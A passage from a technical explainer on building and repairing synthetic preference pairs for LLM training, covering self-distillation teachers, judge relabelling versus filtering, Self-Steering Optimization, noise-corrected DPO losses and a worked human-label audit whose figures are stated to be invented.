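The teacher is the current model rather than a frozen copy, so its responses change as the student learns. If guidance always multiplied the probabilities by the same factors, ten complete rounds would produce the same 99.8% share of over-qualified answers as DPO at β = 0.1. The factors would probably shrink as the model learned to follow the guidance unprompted, but training no longer has the original guided model as a fixed target.

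### Is the guided model the better teacher?

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a reference solution helps a teacher continue partial answers that the student began. When those answers had gone wrong, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a correct result 77% of the time with the right reference and 37% without it. An empty reference also gave 37%, and an unrelated one gave 32%, so the advantage came from the reference's content. When the student's answer was on track, the reference added only about 4 percentage points.

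Even a much better teacher may be impossible to copy, because the student never sees the guidance. In one common form of distillation, the student can at best reproduce the teacher's average behaviour over all the guidance that might accompany the prompt. Suppose 30% of the rubrics for a question about eggs require a warning about altitude, and the teacher includes the warning only when the rubric requires it. The ideal student would include it at random, 30% of the time.

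DPO would go much further. If the unguided model included the warning in 10% of its answers, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would include it in more than 99.9%, although 70% of the rubrics did not call for it. The same would happen with complaints from a minority of users.

The teacher can also refer to guidance that the student has not seen. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) lists this leakage among known failures. Rezaei and colleagues noticed that a teacher could mention the rubric in its reasoning even when told not to, so they trained their reasoning models only on the final answers, which improved results by 2 to 4 points.

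More guidance doesn't always make a better teacher. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the teacher a complete solution with giving it less specific help, such as the name of a strategy, the type of problem or the final answer alone. The best choice depended on the task and the size of the student. How far the guidance initially moved the teacher's predictions from the student's did not predict which student would do best.

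## Which checks and repairs make guided pairs more reliable?

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can have a judge relabel the pairs, drop the doubtful ones, change how the model generates responses, select pairs by a measure of quality, or adjust the training loss. No repair fixes every kind of error, and some can make a systematic error worse.

### Relabelling with a judge

Yang and colleagues tested relabelling in a variant of their method called RLCD-Rescore. The LLaMA model that had written the two responses also judged which was better, and its judgment replaced the original label, which was based on the prompts used to generate the pair. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels.

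| Generator and judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on the same prompts | Helpfulness task | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 54.6% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

Relabelling replaces the guidance's errors with the judge's, so it helps only if the judge is right more often than the original labels. LLaMA-7B could usually write a worse response when asked for one, but it was a very poor judge. Reward models trained on its harmlessness judgments agreed with people only 36% of the time. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, the two kinds of label performed about equally well on helpfulness. Its judgments did best on story outlines, though that result relies on GPT-4, which disagreed with people about outlines in the earlier comparison.

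A developer with a strong judge therefore has good reason to relabel. How the judge scores responses also matters. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs that Llama 3.1 70B had scored in different ways. The trained model averaged 43.5 points across five benchmarks when the judge followed a short instruction and scored each response separately from 0 to 9. Judging the two responses side by side gave 41.5, and adding explanations and detailed, model-written guidelines for the task gave 40.3. Zhang and colleagues had likewise found that judges gained little from rubrics they wrote themselves.

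### Filtering out disagreements

A filter keeps the original labels but drops every pair where a judge disagrees with the label. Suppose the labels are right 75% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The judge then agrees with the label on 65% of pairs, and 92% of those labels are right. The last column of the table gives the equivalent number of error-free pairs for each dataset, calculated with the earlier rule for random errors.

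| Repair | Pairs left from 10,000 | Label accuracy | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 75% | 2,500 |
| Relabelling | 10,000 | 80% | 3,600 |
| Filtering | 6,500 | 92% | 4,650 |

Filtering is the best choice under these assumptions. The 3,500 discarded pairs are worth only about 70 clean ones, because two similarly accurate sources disagree on them.

But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since some pairs are hard for both the generator and the judge. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with the labels and the judge each right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 55% of the time. Filtering raises overall accuracy from 75% to 85%, but accuracy on the hard pairs rises only from 55% to 60%, and their share of the dataset falls from 50% to 36%. Much of the improvement comes from removing hard pairs, where a reward model most needs training data.

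A filter can also add the judge's biases to those of the guidance. Take two responses *a* and *b* to the same prompt, and let *J* be the probability that the judge prefers *a*. A pair with *a* chosen occurs with probability $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and the filter keeps it with probability *J*. A pair with *b* chosen occurs with probability $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$, and the filter keeps it with probability 1 − *J*. The score difference that best fits the remaining pairs is

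$$r(a) - r(b) = \log\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} + \log\frac{J}{1-J}$$

The first term is what a reward model would learn without a filter. The second is the judge's preference, which is the only term left after relabelling.

In the boiled-egg example, a reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs scores an over-qualified answer 0.69 higher than a clear one, which gives it a 67% chance of winning. If the judge also prefers over-qualified answers 80% of the time, filtering increases the gap to 2.08 and the chance of winning to 89%, while relabelling increases the gap only to 1.39. If the judge instead prefers clear answers 80% of the time, both methods correctly reverse the reward model's preference, but relabelling does so more strongly.

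Shen and colleagues tested RMBoost's optional quality filter by training a Gemini-Nano-1 reward model on a mixture of existing and generated pairs, with and without the filter. Skipping it lowered accuracy by 0.56 points on question answering and 1.17 points on general prompts, but did not lower it on summarization. If the researchers tested on about 256 pairs each time, 1.17 points is only three pairs, so the differences could easily be chance. The existing pairs may also have compensated for errors that the filter would have removed. Shen and colleagues reasonably suggest that a developer with little computing power could skip the filter.

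The amount of generated data may matter more than the filter. In a pilot study on question answering, Shen and colleagues mixed seven generated pairs with every existing one, and performance got worse. In their main experiments, generated pairs made up 30–50% of the data. WildFeedback filtered the smaller models' pairs but did not report results without the filter.

### Changing how the model generates responses

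Shen and colleagues also tried taking the chosen response from the data used to teach the model the task, such as a human-written summary, and having the model write a worse version. Compared with ordinary RMBoost, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.8% on question answering and from 77.3% to 79.3% on summarization, but fell from 90.2% to 89.5% on general prompts. With this method, the model no longer has to improve on its own work, but its version must still be worse than the original. The method also works only for prompts that already have a good response.

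*Self-Steering Optimization* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained the generator itself. The researchers were concerned that a request for a bad response often produces text that the policy would never write in response to an ordinary prompt. DPO then lowers the probability of text that was already improbable, which teaches the policy little.

The method has four steps. First, a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes a good and a bad principle for each prompt. For example, one prompt asks the model to order the similes "as thin as a needle", "loud as a thunder" and "as tall as a tree" by a common characteristic. The good principle tells the model to clearly choose a characteristic and explain the order, and the bad one tells it to ignore the task and be vague.

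Second, the policy answers each prompt three times: with the good principle ($y^+$), with the bad principle ($y^-$) and with no principle ($y^o$). Third, Xiang and colleagues train a copy of the policy on these responses to become a data generator. Its loss is the sum of two parts:

$$L^+ = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+;\, y^+ \succ y^-) + \gamma L_{\text{imitate}}(x^+, y^+)$$

$$L^- = L_{\text{DPO}}(x^-;\, y^o \succ y^+) + \gamma L_{\text{imitate}}(x^-, y^o)$$

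Here $x^+$ is the prompt with the good principle, $x^-$ is the prompt with the bad principle, ≻ separates the chosen response from the rejected one, and γ is 0.1. The first part trains the generator to write good responses when given the good principle. The second trains it to write something like its usual unguided response when given the bad principle. In the fourth step, the generator produces new pairs, and the original policy learns from them with ordinary DPO.

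Using the unguided response for the second part matters because the more obvious choice, $y^-$, would make the generator even better at writing bad responses. When Xiang and colleagues used $y^-$ instead, the final policies' AlpacaEval 2 scores fell from 35.0% to 31.8% for Llama 3 and from 43.0% to 38.6% for Qwen 2.

The next table compares Self-Steering Optimization with pairs from an untrained generator that used the same principles. The first two models had learned from example responses but had no preference training, while the last two were finished assistants. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

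| Policy | Before training | Untrained generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no preference training | 20.6% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B, no preference training | 20.1% | 37.7% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, finished assistant | 20.1% | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B, finished assistant | 19.5% | 34.7% | 36.5% |

Training the generator added more than 5 points for the first two models but only 1.8 for each finished assistant. The Llama assistant's starting score may be a copying error, because both its AlpacaEval scores match those of the Qwen model above it. This doesn't affect the comparison between generators.

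The trained generator also produced better data for reward models on average. Adding its pairs to Skywork, an established preference dataset, raised the RewardBench score from 84.5% to 86.3%, while adding the untrained generator's pairs lowered it to 83.5%. But the gain came entirely from reasoning questions and easier chat questions. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.4% on difficult chat questions and from 88.2% to 86.6% on safety questions.

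Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the two responses to each of 200 prompts, in both orders, and report that training the generator maintained or improved label accuracy. This is encouraging, but the generator learns to widen any difference the principles produce, wanted or not. If the good principle makes answers to simple questions needlessly long, training will reinforce that. Opposite guidance can also cancel side effects that both prompts share, but moving the rejected response towards an unguided one can undo this.

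### Choosing which pairs to keep

When a developer has several responses to each prompt, which two they pair affects training even if all the labels are right. In experiments by He and colleagues, the responses came from the model being trained and from 17 open models. Training worked best when the two responses in a pair were 2 or 3 points apart on the judge's scale of 0 to 9. Average benchmark scores were 1.3 points lower with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points lower with a gap of 4 or more. Among pairs with similar gaps, training on those whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave benchmark results 9.4 points higher than training on those whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

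Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, also found that training works better when the rejected response is poor but not the worst available. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and always used a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean. Llama 3 8B reached 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, but 42.6% when it was the lowest-scoring of the 200 and 34.6% when it was only one standard deviation below the chosen response. Negative prompts that demand terrible responses may therefore produce pairs that are accurately labelled but still poor training data.

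In nearly all guided pairs, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response from another. He and colleagues examined this feature in another experiment. In their best arrangement, each pair contained one response from the model in training and one from another model, and either could be the better one. They then kept the same proportions but took all the chosen responses from one source and all the rejected responses from the other. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

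| Source of the chosen response | Source of the rejected response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either | The other | 29.4 |
| The model in training | Other models | 23.4 |
| Other models | The model in training | 15.9 |

He and colleagues think the policy learned to recognize a response's source instead of its quality. They report that the model averaged 16.9 on these benchmarks before training, so the last arrangement made it slightly worse. Designs in which a teacher writes the chosen response and the student writes the rejected one resemble that arrangement. Such designs can still work, as they did for Maiya and colleagues' personas, but those students had two extra terms in their loss to keep training stable.

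This result favours relabelling over filtering. A judge that relabels pairs will sometimes mark the unguided response as chosen, so whether a response was guided predicts its label less reliably. A filter removes those pairs, so the guided response is the chosen one in every remaining pair.

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, proposed a way to select pairs without a judge. They calculate how probable each response is under DPO's reference model and keep the pair if the two probabilities are far enough apart:

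$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|}\right| \geq \delta$$

Dividing by each response's length, |*y*|, makes long and short responses comparable. In the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs with a larger gap also tended to differ more in their GPT-4 quality scores. Selecting such pairs raised Llama 3 8B's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10, from 7.40 with all the data to 7.80 with 31% of it. Llama 3.1 improved from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57% of the data, and Mistral 7B from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70%. The gain for Llama 3 disappeared when the researchers increased DPO's constant β from 0.01 to 0.1.

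The rule keeps or drops a pair based only on the size of the gap, regardless of which response the label favours, so it can't correct a preference that the guidance has reversed. It may also work less well on guided pairs than on UltraFeedback's, where GPT-4 had scored both responses. Guidance can make a response improbable just by changing its style. The rule would then keep the pairs in which guidance changed the wording most, which may not be those in which it improved the response most.

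### Allowing for wrong labels in the loss

A developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can leave them in the dataset and correct the loss instead. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) builds on a correction that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024 for labels that flip at a constant rate ε:

$$L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,L(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

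$L(y_c, y_r)$ is the ordinary DPO loss, and $L(y_r, y_c)$ is the loss with the two responses swapped. If 20% of labels are wrong, the loss counts 1.33 times for the given label and −0.33 times for the opposite one. To see why this works, write $L_1$ for the loss with the correct label and $L_2$ for the loss with the wrong one. A share 1 − ε of labels are correct and a share ε are wrong, so the average corrected loss is

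$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_1 - \varepsilon L_2\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_2 - \varepsilon L_1\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = L_1$$

The terms with $L_2$ cancel, leaving the loss on error-free labels. Random errors therefore no longer tend to shrink a model's preferences, though individual labels remain as noisy as before.

The correction can do harm when the errors are concentrated in certain prompts. Take the earlier dataset in which labels are right on 80% of pairs for most prompts but only 20% for simple questions, and 74% overall. Suppose also that people agree on which response is better in every pair. A developer who knows only the average would set ε to 0.26. If the better response is the chosen one in a share *s* of pairs, the corrected loss treats that share as

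$$\frac{s - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

This gives 112.5% for most prompts and −12.5% for simple questions. When a share is below 0% or above 100%, no finite gap between the two responses' scores is best, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The direction is right on most prompts, but on simple questions the model becomes ever more confident in the worse response. With separate rates of 20% for most prompts and 80% for simple questions, the formula gives the correct share of 100% for both.

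*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate differ between examples for this reason, and contrasts its loss with cDPO, an earlier method that uses one rate for all examples. These rates are hard to find. If the guided response is always chosen, the labels look the same whether guidance helped or not. Even when each response is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, a response chosen 20% of the time could be one that people dislike or one they like but that is usually mislabeled. A method has to assume something about where the errors fall, or use some human labels.

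Pan and colleagues assume that similar examples should have similar labels. In the HelpSteer test, their method raised the variation explained from 9% to 31%, while a correction with fixed error rates reached only 11.6% and three existing methods that let the error rate vary between examples reached 17.5% to 27.5%. Their method also requires the developer to choose what share of the data to keep. A share of about one minus the error rate worked best, but a developer who hasn't checked any labels would have to guess that share.

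### A worked audit

Human labels on a small sample can supply the missing error rates. For example, a developer with 40,000 guided pairs could sort the prompts by type (advice, explanations, simple factual questions and stories) and draw pairs at random from each type.

Several people compare the responses blind, with ties allowed, until there are 200 pairs of each type in which they have a preference. This gives a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. A judge then assesses the same 800 pairs. These are invented results:

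| Type of prompt | Pairs in the dataset | Label right | Judge right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 15,000 | 82% | 76% | Keep the labels |
| Explanations | 10,000 | 68% | 79% | Relabel with the judge |
| Simple factual questions | 10,000 | 30% | 85% | Relabel with the judge |
| Stories | 5,000 | 52% | 55% | Drop |

About 62% of the labels are right overall, but guidance usually makes answers to simple questions worse. After the repairs, 35,000 pairs remain, and about 82% of their labels are right.

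For explanations, the developer should check whether the judge's 11-point lead over the labels could be due to chance. If the two disagree on 80 of the 200 pairs, with the judge right on 51 and the label right on the other 29, the margin of error on that lead is about 9 points, so relabelling is probably worthwhile. If the lead were only 4 points, the developer could keep the labels or audit more pairs.

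About 70% of the labels for simple questions are likely wrong, so without a good judge, the developer could improve them by reversing them all. The judge is more accurate, at 85% overall, but its accuracy may depend on which response people prefer. For example, it could be right 96% of the time when people prefer the unguided response but only 60% of the time when they prefer the guided one. Relabelling with this judge would then still teach the model too strong a preference for unguided answers.

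The story pairs are not worth keeping, because even with the judge's labels, 5,000 pairs at 55% accuracy contain about as much information as 50 correctly labeled ones. If stories matter to the product, the developer would do better to write new guidance or pay for human labels.

The chosen types may also hide a problem, because some requests for advice might really be simple questions, such as which setting to use for a wool jumper. Readers can briefly note why they rejected a guided response. If many notes are about needless length on short questions, the developer can make those questions a separate type and draw a new sample from it.

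Finally, the developer should audit a fresh sample from the repaired dataset with new human labels. The developer used the first sample to decide which labels to keep and when to trust the judge, so results on that sample will tend to make those decisions look better than they are. The new labels can also test a reward model trained on the repaired pairs, again by type of prompt, to check that it scores the better answers to simple questions higher.
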